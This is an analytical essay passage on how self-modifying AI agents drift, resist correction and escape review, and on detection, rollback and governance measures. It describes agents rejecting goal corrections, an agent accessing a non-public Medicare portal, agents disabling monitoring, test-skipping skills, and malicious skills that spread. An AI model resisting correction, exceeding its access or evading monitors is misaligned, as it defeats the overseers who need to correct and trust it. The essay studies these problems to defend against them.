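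*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, applies the idea to safety. It calls an agent "teachable" if, after any self-modification it is allowed to make, it can still learn from human corrections and apply them to new cases. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections could lose this ability if it gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight.

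If each edit reduced that weight by 2%, corrections would have 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of their original effect after 100 edits. In the drift model, a correction strength of 0.1 would fall to about 0.013, and the long-run departure would rise from 0.5 points to 3.8. This could happen without any fall in the agent's task scores.

The evidence that this happens is thin so far. The three researchers trained a small classifier up to a fixed limit and let another copy continue past it. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both received the same corrections, the copy that had continued gained about 12% less, 0.0044 compared with 0.0050. Both gains were tiny, and the reported spread around each was several times larger than the difference between them. The researchers call the study a toy, and its classifiers did not redesign themselves.

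### Why present agents may guard very little

A system can preserve a goal only if the goal stays stable long enough to protect. A language-model agent takes much of its purpose from its prompt, its notes and its current task. In the stock-trading experiments, some models that took over from a drifted model inherited its drift. An agent in that position would judge a rewrite of itself by the drifted goal, and if it protected that goal well, it would resist attempts to correct the drift.

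An agent also can't protect its goals from a rewrite if it can't tell how the rewrite would affect them. It may be able to report that it values careful testing, but it can't read its own weights to find out whether a rewrite would weaken that preference. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent knows how its modified self will behave, but nobody could have read the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved harness and predicted how much the harness would help each model.

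An agent that has a stable goal and intends to keep it can still adopt edits that work against that goal, because it can misjudge their effects. Suppose that 100 proposed edits would each set the goal back by one unit, and that the agent's estimates of their effects have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 16 of the 100 edits will look beneficial, and the agent will adopt them.

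Networks add a difficulty that the theorems for single agents don't cover. Each of the company's agents may correctly judge that a skill serves its own job, but no agent has the goal of maintaining the whole library. The share of untested repairs would still rise even if all 1,000 agents preserved their goals.

For present agents, then, the fourth premise looks fairly secure when applied to goals. It would be weaker for agents that had stable goals and could predict the effects of their edits, and developers are trying to build agents with better foresight.

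### The dilemma between stability and correction

Suppose the company's engineers discover that they gave an agent the wrong goal. The agent aims for repairs that hold up, but the engineers also want customers to have agreed to the repairs, so they propose a new utility function. The agent judges the proposal by its current goal. Waiting for customers to agree would reduce the number of sound repairs from 76 to 70, so the agent rejects the change for the same reason it rejected the harmful rewrite. Its calculation doesn't distinguish drift from correction, because both would replace its current goal.

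Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent will resist designers who try to fix a badly specified utility function. If the designers instead build it to learn its goal gradually from people, it may prefer to rewrite itself so that it stops learning, since further learning would change its current goal. It may even stop exploring unfamiliar options, because exploring usually gives worse results in the short run.

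In the drift model, suppose that guarding its goals makes an agent ten times better at refusing harmful edits, which lowers the bias from 0.05 to 0.005, but also ten times harder to correct, which lowers the correction strength from 0.1 to 0.01. The long-run mean departure stays at 0.5 points. But a fault that enters another way, such as through a bad update from the supplier, now takes about 69 changes to shrink by half instead of about 7.

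Giving agents weaker goals doesn't avoid the dilemma. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* distinguishes an agent that resists correction from one that can no longer absorb it, and the second can't be corrected even if it has no motive to resist.

A correctable system would have to reject its own edits to its goals but accept edits from the people responsible for it. Researchers call this property corrigibility. Demski and colleagues describe it as a form of trust in which the AI system does not want to interfere when a person sets out to modify it. That rules out encouraging or manipulating the person as well as obstructing them, since an agent that talked its engineers into a change would in effect be making the change itself.

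This trust, and any other properties it depends on, would also have to persist through every rewrite. An agent that accepts correction today might still build a successor that doesn't. The Löbian obstacle makes it difficult to prove in general that the trust and these properties would persist, and the probabilistic results don't yet cover realistic agents.

The design would therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's own reasoning. The 2026 paper on teachability proposes a gate that rejects edits that would make the agent too hard to correct, and reserving some capacity to learn that ordinary optimisation can't use up. It also proposes testing this capacity directly by giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The company could do this by introducing a harmless new rule each month and checking whether agents apply it to jobs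 that the rule's examples didn't mention.

The gate has to be somewhere the agent can't edit, such as a separate approval system or protected hardware. The invented company keeps its approval rules in the harness, and every agent can rewrite its own harness.

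## Whether people can notice the changes in time

If the agents' own goals and tests don't stop harmful edits, the invented company has to rely on its engineers. The fifth premise is that people can't notice the departure and undo it in time. Noticing comes first, because engineers rarely undo a change they don't know about.

When people say that AI will "outpace" human oversight, they may mean that changes could arrive faster than people can review them, or that a harmful change could spread within the detection delay, the time between the change taking effect and a responsible person learning of it. A company can have either problem without the other. Ten thousand spelling corrections a day would overwhelm a team of reviewers without doing any damage. A single bad skill could reach 1,000 agents overnight, even if reviewers had few other changes to check that week.

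### When changes arrive faster than reviews

In the earlier examples, each of the company's agents made one lasting edit a week. Suppose each now makes about four, for a total of 600 edits a day, and the engineers can review 400. The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 6,000 after 30 days. An edit that joins the queue at that point waits 6,000/400 = 15 days for review, and the wait gets half a day longer every day.

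If changes take effect before review, a fault that only a reviewer would spot stays in use until someone reviews it. By the time an engineer reads the change, the agents have made another 9,000 changes, and some of those may build on it.

The company can fix this without hiring anyone. Suppose an automatic check can safely clear half the changes, such as those that only correct comments in the code. The engineers then have to review 300 changes a day and have time for 400, so no backlog forms. If the company installs the check on day 30, the engineers will clear the existing queue in 60 days. But the check has to be safe. One that cleared every skill under ten lines would shorten the queue just as well, but could let through a skill that skips tests.

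### How many harmful changes come before the first detection

A company that can't review every change can review a sample. Suppose its engineers review 10% of changes, chosen at random, and catch half of the harmful ones they review. They then have a 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% chance of catching any given harmful change. On average, the first one they catch is the 20th (1/0.05 = 20), and the previous 19 are already in use.

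Luck makes a big difference. Half the time, the first detection comes by the 14th harmful change, but about 5% of the time the company detects none of the first 60. The delay in days also depends on how rare harmful changes are. If 1% of the 600 daily changes are harmful, 20 of them take just over three days to arrive. If only 0.1% are, they take 33 days.

Reviewers who catch half of harmful changes might have an even chance with each one, or they might always recognise one kind and never another. The average wait for the first detection is the same in both cases, but in the second, the kind they never recognise keeps building up. If 0.1% of changes are harmful and half of those are of that kind, the company has about 110 of them after a year.

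Both calculations assume that an engineer can recognise a harmful change by reading it. Drift often consists of changes that look fine individually, as the three edits to the test-skipping skill did. To notice drift, engineers have to measure their combined effect by running the approved version and the current one on the same jobs.

Detecting a small change in behavior takes a lot of data. Suppose the approved version takes 30% of its risky actions without asking and the current one takes 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 1,400 risky actions from each version. To detect a rise of one percentage point, they need about 33,000 from each. In the earlier drift model without correction, the average departure reaches 5 points after 100 changes, which takes four hours at 600 changes a day. Engineers couldn't repeat the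 comparison that often by hand, but they could automate it.

### Evidence on the speed of code and of review

*When AI Builds Itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026 (not the engineering blog post of the same title), reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. But the number of lines matters for review, because somebody has to read them, and Anthropic says that human review has become a new bottleneck.

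According to the same essay, GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, enough to match the 2025 total in under four weeks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can examine before it is merged. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

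| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and that the number nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

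Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the fifth premise, since review decreased without a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues caution that these short-term measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

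Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

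*On Autopilot?* (2026) also studied open-source projects and found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of these came from people with no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects approved these outsiders' contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, the reverse of the pattern for work people did without AI.

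These studies show that people review a smaller share of the code when AI writes more of it. They aren't evidence of drift, because nearly all of the code is ordinary software that passes through some process before it merges, and the agent that writes it doesn't change its own harness. The invented company's agents change themselves and can put the changes into use without asking anyone, so its engineers start from a worse position.

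### Seeing a change is not understanding it

A reviewer who opens a change may still not know what it does. At the company in He's study, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. If a typical reviewer's pull requests grew at the same rate as the median, that reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to review. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment, while the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Some silent approvals follow a careful reading, but the records don't show which ones.

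The people who direct the agents can lose track too. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

Changes to weights are even harder to notice, because engineers can find them only by testing the model, and tests can easily miss rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 disaster at least once, the engineers need about 30,000 test tasks. If the disaster happens only under a condition that the tests never include, such as a repair due within the hour, running more of the same tests won't reveal it.

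Complete records help less than one might hope. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days. The agents kept diaries, voted on rules, and could write new tools. Four of the towns each used a different company's model, and the fifth used a mixture. All five began with the same roles and conditions, and the software logged every action, message and vote. The outcomes ranged from stable government by debate to the loss of the entire population.

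The experiment is partly good news for monitoring, because the towns had visibly diverged within a week. But agents in the mixed town behaved differently from agents running on the same models in single-model towns, so testing each model by itself would have missed part of what happened. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company behind the platform, argues that ordinary benchmarks aren't built to reveal this kind of influence between agents.

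A log also doesn't identify causes. The agents received live news and weather, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to trace their behaviour to any one feedback loop. Each population had only one town, so chance may explain some of the differences. People also have to be able to read the log, which is harder if agents write in shorthand, as the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 did at first.

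### What Rice's theorem rules out

No automatic checker can determine with certainty what every new program will do, although one that could would solve much of this problem. This limit follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can give the right answer for every possible program.

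No checking program can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs a command to delete customer data. Suppose one could. To find out whether some program P ever finishes, an engineer could write a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and then outputs the delete command. The new program outputs that command if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

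The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives a verdict, is always right and works on every program. A company can give up any one of these requirements. It can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject the changes that get this result along with the bad ones. It can accept occasional errors, which occur with every test. Or it can restrict what agents may write. If a skill could only turn ten settings on or off, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible skills, and engineers could test them all.

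The theorem also doesn't apply to the text of a program. A simple search can find every skill that contains the usual command for skipping tests, though an agent might achieve the same effect with different words.

The main obstacle to checking models is the number of possible inputs. A model of fixed size that accepts inputs of limited length always finishes running, so in principle a checker could try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs 100 items long, which is far too many to try.

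Akkil and colleagues cite related research for the claim that no program can always decide whether a model's output has a forbidden meaning. They conclude that training and filters can't guarantee safety on their own. That seems right, but the fifth premise can be false even without a guarantee. A monitor that detected most harmful changes within a day would often be enough to make it false.

### How long detection has taken

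The best-documented recent delay concerns Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model the task of researching public spending on medicines. The model found a way into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that was not public. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, based on emails and messages that a minister released to parliament:

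| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |

The detection delay was up to 54 days for OpenAI and 84 for the agency, so its length depends on who counts as responsible. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time before OpenAI noticed the access. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before emailing the agency, and the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and admits that it should have handled its response better.

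OpenAI could have found the access earlier, because it had the records. But it began the review that uncovered the incident, which covered billions of training and evaluation runs, only after the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, the delay might have been much longer. Even in 54 days, a change whose carriers double every five days could reach most of the invented company.

In the Medicare incident, the agent did something unauthorised but did not change itself, so this was not drift. It happened during training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The incident therefore shows only how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed in a company's own logs. A gradual change in behaviour would probably be harder to find, because no single log entry would look like a break-in.

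Other delays have been shorter. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, 13 days after it launched the agents involved. It later began to monitor models in real time during training, with alarms for unauthorised internet access. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is good evidence that long delays depend partly on what monitoring a company chooses to build.

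All these figures come from incidents that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate the typical delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was still reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Any incident it found from the start of that period would have gone unnoticed for about 11 months. Anthropic testified that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of such breaches on Australian government websites.

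California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly.

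OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI could report only the cases it noticed, so even an accurate count doesn't show how long it took to notice them or how many it missed.

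### AI reviewers and their blind spots

AI can speed up reviewing changes as well as writing them, and a company can make every change wait until its review is complete. With both measures, changes would never take effect faster than reviewers could check them, however fast the agents worked.

If the invented company held back all 600 daily changes until an engineer had read them, no unread change could do harm, but the agents would have to make a third fewer changes or the queue would keep growing. Anthropic's essay describes the general problem as Amdahl's law, which states that the slowest remaining part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose that a change used to take four hours to write and one to review. If agents cut the writing time to nothing, the process becomes five times as fast, and only a shorter review can make it faster still. The company in He's study faced a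 similar choice and kept pace by routing work around human reviewers.

There is some evidence that AI reviewers help. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic ran it on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. If such a reviewer read all of the invented company's changes and caught a third of the harmful ones, the first detection would come after three harmful changes on average, compared with 20 for the engineers' sample.

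But two-thirds of those bugs would still have got through. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had made and missed, so the test mostly measured how well a model finds people's errors. A model may be worse at finding errors in code written by another copy of itself, since paired agents running the same model usually failed on the same missions in the experiment described earlier, and model reviewers approved a contaminated agent's harmful edits.

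Monitors can also stop working because of the agents they watch. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. At the invented company, where each agent can edit its own logging, an edit intended as tidying could have the same effect.

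Shared blind spots are hard to discover because they distort attempts to measure them. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by counting how many from one catch turn up in a second, and engineers can estimate the number of harmful edits in a similar way from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. If each reviewer finds 27 harmful edits and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 27 × 27/24, or about 30. The two have found 30 different edits between them, so they seem to have missed almost nothing, even if there are many more that neither can detect.

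The method assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose there were 100 harmful edits, and both reviewers run on a model that can recognise only 30 of them. They would produce the same lists and the same estimate, while the other 70 stayed in use. The engineers could learn more by planting harmful edits and counting how many the reviewers catch, but this would test only for the kinds of harm they thought to plant.

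## Whether the changes can be undone or prevented

If an engineer at the invented company discovers the test-skipping skill on day 60, whether the fifth premise holds depends on what she can do about it.

An operator could stop a harmful action, restore an earlier version of an agent, or remove the cause from every descendant, meaning every later version or other system that has inherited the change. A company can stop and restore agents every day without removing the fault, though people might call any of the three responses "fixing it".

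### Stopping, restoring and removing

The engineer sees an agent about to send an untested repair to customers and blocks it. This protects those customers, but the agent still has the skill and will skip the tests on its next small repair. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool announced in November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Stopping a job quickly is valuable, but the next job will load the same skill.

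She then rolls the agent's harness back to the version from the first day, and the agent runs its tests again. But the skill is still the fastest option in the shared library, so the agent could start skipping tests again when it next searches there, possibly by the next morning.

So she deletes the library entry too. By this time, suppose that 200 agents hold something that came from it:

- 120 have an exact copy in their own harness.
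- 50 have the version that raised the limit to fifty lines, some of them under another name.
- 30 never saved the skill but have a note that sums it up, such as "small repairs don't need the slow tests".

A search for the skill's name finds the exact copies and some of the altered ones. A search for the command that skips tests finds the rest of the altered ones, but not the notes. The engineer also has to decide whether to delete the routine that splits large repairs into forty-line pieces, which is harder because the routine isn't itself faulty. It contains nothing about tests and does no harm if every agent runs tests. But if one agent still has the fifty-line version, the routine lets large repairs go untested again.

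Chen and colleagues point out that an attack needs only one path to succeed, whereas a recovery has to cover every place where the change could take effect again. They recommend isolating a faulty item and recording its lineage before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find its copies. They also argue that anyone claiming recovery should claim it only for the descendants they have found, repaired and tested, and should state which ones they could not reach.

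Removal doesn't have to be perfect if the engineer first closes enough of the routes by which the skill spreads. If she has a 95% chance of finding each of the 200 descendants, she misses ten on average. In the earlier example, each carrier passed the skill to two others (R = 2). At that rate, the ten would grow to more than 200 again in about five rounds, or at most 25 days. If she has closed enough routes to bring R down to 0.8, the ten lead to a total of about 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 carriers, including themselves, before the skill dies out.

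Some effects remain even after complete removal. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, notes that rolling back software does not repair a damaged object. The company has a similar problem, because two months of untested repairs are still in its customers' software.

### What researchers know about repair

Chen and colleagues' survey, dated October 2026, is the broadest review of this evidence. They found that the 683 papers in their pool concentrate on what enters an agent's memory, what the agent later retrieves and uses, and how to block a harmful action when the agent attempts it. There is little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when a repaired system starts changing itself again.

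The survey also graded 12 families of benchmarks by the stages of an incident that each one tests. Most directly tested whether a stored item could cause harm, but none directly tested a rollback of the agent's stored state, and only two tested it in part. This doesn't show that repair fails, but it leaves a company that plans to rely on repair with little evidence that it will work. The survey's search aimed to cover the known mechanisms, not to estimate how common each one is, and its pool of papers includes many preprints.

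The few available results on deletion are discouraging. In one test of an attack called SkillJack, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still worked after the record the skill came from was deleted. In another test, called EVOMAL, researchers planted eight malicious skills. Agents copied the harmful pattern while writing their own skills and produced between 31 and 64 new malicious ones, depending on the model, which deleting the original eight would not have removed.

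Both tests involved deliberate attacks, and Chen and colleagues say no one has established how often agents drift without an attacker. A well-meant shortcut might spread less than code designed to spread, or it might spread more because it is useful.

Even a complete removal may not last. The company's tests are still slow, so the logs that led one agent to write the skill in the second week could lead another to write it again in the tenth. Chen and colleagues propose letting agents continue to change for a stated number of updates after a repair, then repeating the same tests. If the fault returns, engineers should find out whether a copy survived, which would require a better search, or an agent wrote the skill again independently, which would suggest that the company should make its tests faster.

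### Repairing the failed version or the original

Zhang and colleagues also studied how systems recover in the permission-check experiments. They collected 42 programs that had become unsafe while three models (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) were optimising them. The same models were then given a full set of tests and details of the failures, and tried to repair the programs over six generations.

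In one arm of the experiment, each model edited the failed program, and in the other it edited the original program, which had been correct. The original did not automatically go back into use, so the arms differed only in the code the model started from. After six generations, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the failed version, compared with only one when they had edited the original.

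The advantage of starting from the original code depended on the model. Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point, while Qwen3 Coder showed the largest gap between the two. Stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, left far fewer programs unsafe when attempting the same repairs. A weaker model presumably has more trouble noticing the mistaken assumption built into failed code, which it doesn't need to do if it starts from the original.

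A related experiment examined what should run while the repair is under way. In six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while falling back to the original restored safety every time. Both policies faced the same proposals, so the difference came entirely from the choice of which program to run.

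A change in the rules can make an old version unsafe, so Zhang and colleagues recommend restoring a version only if it passes the current tests, and pausing the system if no version passes. At the invented company, restoring the version from the first day might reopen a security hole that an agent closed on day 20.

These repairs had advantages that a company may lack. Each program was small, its rules were exact, and the researchers had an original they knew to be correct. The company has an approved version from the first day, but nobody has written down exactly which repairs need testing.

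### Measures that reduce the need for repair

Repair is uncertain, so it makes sense to prevent changes from spreading or building up. Each measure in the table weakens at least one premise of the drift argument, but each has a limit.

| Measure | Premise it weakens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator the agents cannot edit | The systems' own tests don't stop drift | It judges only what someone thought to test |
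| Separate rights to propose and to deploy | Systems can alter themselves | The approver may be careless or have the same blind spots |
| Signed versions and records of ancestry | People can't undo changes in time | A signature shows who approved a skill, not whether it is safe |
| Staged release | People can't notice changes in time | A slow-acting fault can pass every stage |
| Limits on the rate of change | Changes build up faster than people correct them | Drift may continue at a slower pace |
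| Restricted sharing | Changes pass between systems | Useful repairs also spread more slowly |
| Expiry of learned state | Changes add up | Agents may keep renewing a popular fault |

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping audit logs, recovery records and the credentials used to enforce the rules where the agents can't write to them, so that the evaluator is beyond the agents' reach. The agents can still be told which tools they may use and how to ask for help. The researchers consider hiding the controls completely neither necessary nor sufficient.

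They also propose that the evaluator should first exclude any change that is unauthorized or can't be undone, then rank the rest by usefulness. The invented company's library effectively only ranks changes, since agents adopt whatever saves them time.

A good evaluator also considers skills in combination. ChainGuard, one of the defences in the survey, checks each new skill against those already installed. In a test with chains of skills that were harmful only together, this reduced successful attacks from 69.0% to 22.5%, while the share of ordinary work that passed hardly changed. A similar check might flag a routine for splitting repairs as risky if the library also exempts small repairs from testing.

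If the right to propose edits is separate from the right to put them into use, agents can propose as many edits as they like while someone else decides which ones to adopt. Zhang and colleagues' results support putting the strictest check at deployment. After the permission rules changed, they retested either the program that a model was about to edit or the program that was about to run. When they checked only the program to be edited, 22 of 72 histories had an unsafe program in use. When they checked the program to be run, none did on the original tests and two did on a separate set.

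Signed versions make it easier to find and revoke what the company has approved. EVOMAL proposes a gate that blocks unsigned skills from circulating, but the gate doesn't repair existing copies, and it works only if nobody can forge a signature. Ancestry records can also be incomplete. If an agent reads a skill and writes its own version without recording the source, the records won't link the new version to the original.

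In a staged release, a change reaches a few agents first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes a broadly similar sequence for the company's models, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse when the public gets access.

Suppose the invented company tries each new skill on ten agents for a week, then on 100 for another week, before giving it to all 1,000. Each agent makes ten repairs a day, and a faulty skill causes a visible failure in one out of 1,000 repairs. The first stage covers 700 repairs and has about a 50% chance of showing at least one failure, while the second covers 7,000 and has a 99.9% chance. But if untested repairs take two months to fail, the skill passes both stages.

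A limit on the rate of change works best if correction happens on a schedule. Without correction, the limit only delays the same departure. Suppose that in the drift model each change still adds 0.05 points on average, and correction removes a tenth of the departure every day, however many changes arrive. At 100 changes a day, the agents gain 5 points a day and the mean departure settles at 5/0.1 = 50 points. At ten changes a day, it settles at 5 points.

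To restrict sharing, engineers could divide the 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50, each with its own skill library. A bad skill would then reach at most 50 agents unless someone promoted it to the other groups. Engineers could also go back to comparing groups to find faults, which doesn't work when every agent has the same fault. The separation isn't complete, because all the agents run on one model and might invent the same shortcut separately.

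MAPLE-Guard checks what agents write to memory, what they retrieve, and what passes from private to shared memory. Tests of it suggest that controls on sharing can work. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another, but the tests covered only deliberate attacks.

A company can also limit how agents may use a shared item. Chen and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers labelled stored notes with how much authority each one had. The labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases, without reducing authorised work. An agent could then use a note that the billing tests are slow to plan its schedule, but not as permission to skip the tests.

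Expiry limits accumulation because old changes disappear unless somebody has a reason to keep them. A skill might lapse after 30 days. But if each use renews it, a test-skipping skill that agents use often will outlast almost everything else in the library, so renewal must depend on a person's approval or an independent test. An altered copy should also keep the original's expiry date, or agents could extend a skill's life by making small edits.

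### Rules on self-modification

Several sets of rules address AI systems that improve themselves, but they differ in whether they are binding and how they define improvement.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that thousands of scholars and industry leaders endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. One principle calls for strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The invented company designed its agents to improve themselves, but a library that slowly fills with bad skills might not meet the principle's condition of a rapid increase.

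In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton, signed a statement in Beijing that set a broader red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Read literally, this covers a coding agent that writes itself a better file viewer. It is less clear what counts as approval. The invented company's engineers approved the whole arrangement on the first day but none of the later edits. Neither the principles nor the statement is legally binding.

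The thresholds that AI companies set for themselves are more precise, but they concern how much a model can do. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement:

- **High:** The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls.
- **Critical:** The model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI then commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

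A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI's framework never defines adequate safeguards for the Critical level. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 documentation. The framework does require a halt until the safeguards are defined, but OpenAI would write that definition and also judge whether its model had reached the threshold.

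The framework may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced work on stronger safeguards throughout training, citing the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about the hacking abilities of its Astra model.

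Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used similar measures. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one level at AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and another at AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher and another for dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capability.

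A harness edit could help a model reach one of these thresholds, because better tools make an agent more capable. The test-skipping skill makes agents less careful but not more capable, so it would not help them reach any self-improvement threshold, even after it had spread to all 1,000 agents.

A newer proposal has the same limitation. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on capability and proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. The invented company's model has the same weights throughout, so harness edits would not change its perplexity on a given text. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

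Company frameworks began as voluntary commitments. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, but the developers decide most of what it contains and can revise it.

In the European Union, the AI Act binds companies that put general-purpose models on the market. Its accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, covers four main risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four. Providers that follow the code are also expected to consider whether a model can improve itself or modify the environment in which it runs. This comes closer to covering harness edits than the company thresholds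 do.

But these duties fall on the model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. The invented company does no training, so these provisions would require its supplier to assess the model but would not require the company to review its agents' edits to their harnesses.

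### What the measures cost

Controls take computing power and get in the way of useful work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a strict system of single-use permissions reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 43.8 percentage points with a DeepSeek model and by 35.4 with a Qwen model. Better design can reduce this loss. A more flexible version of the system let both models complete more tasks, and the researchers saw no unsafe effects in 864 attack trials.

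Some protections reduce performance mainly on later tasks, so a company that measures only current work would miss most of the loss. SafeEvolve repairs risky skills and retires those that continue to cause trouble. In tests with deliberately malicious tasks, it reduced harm that carried over to later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. The success rate on current work fell only from 58.4% to 58.0%, but the success rate on later tasks that reused what the agents had learned fell from 53.3% to 40.7%.

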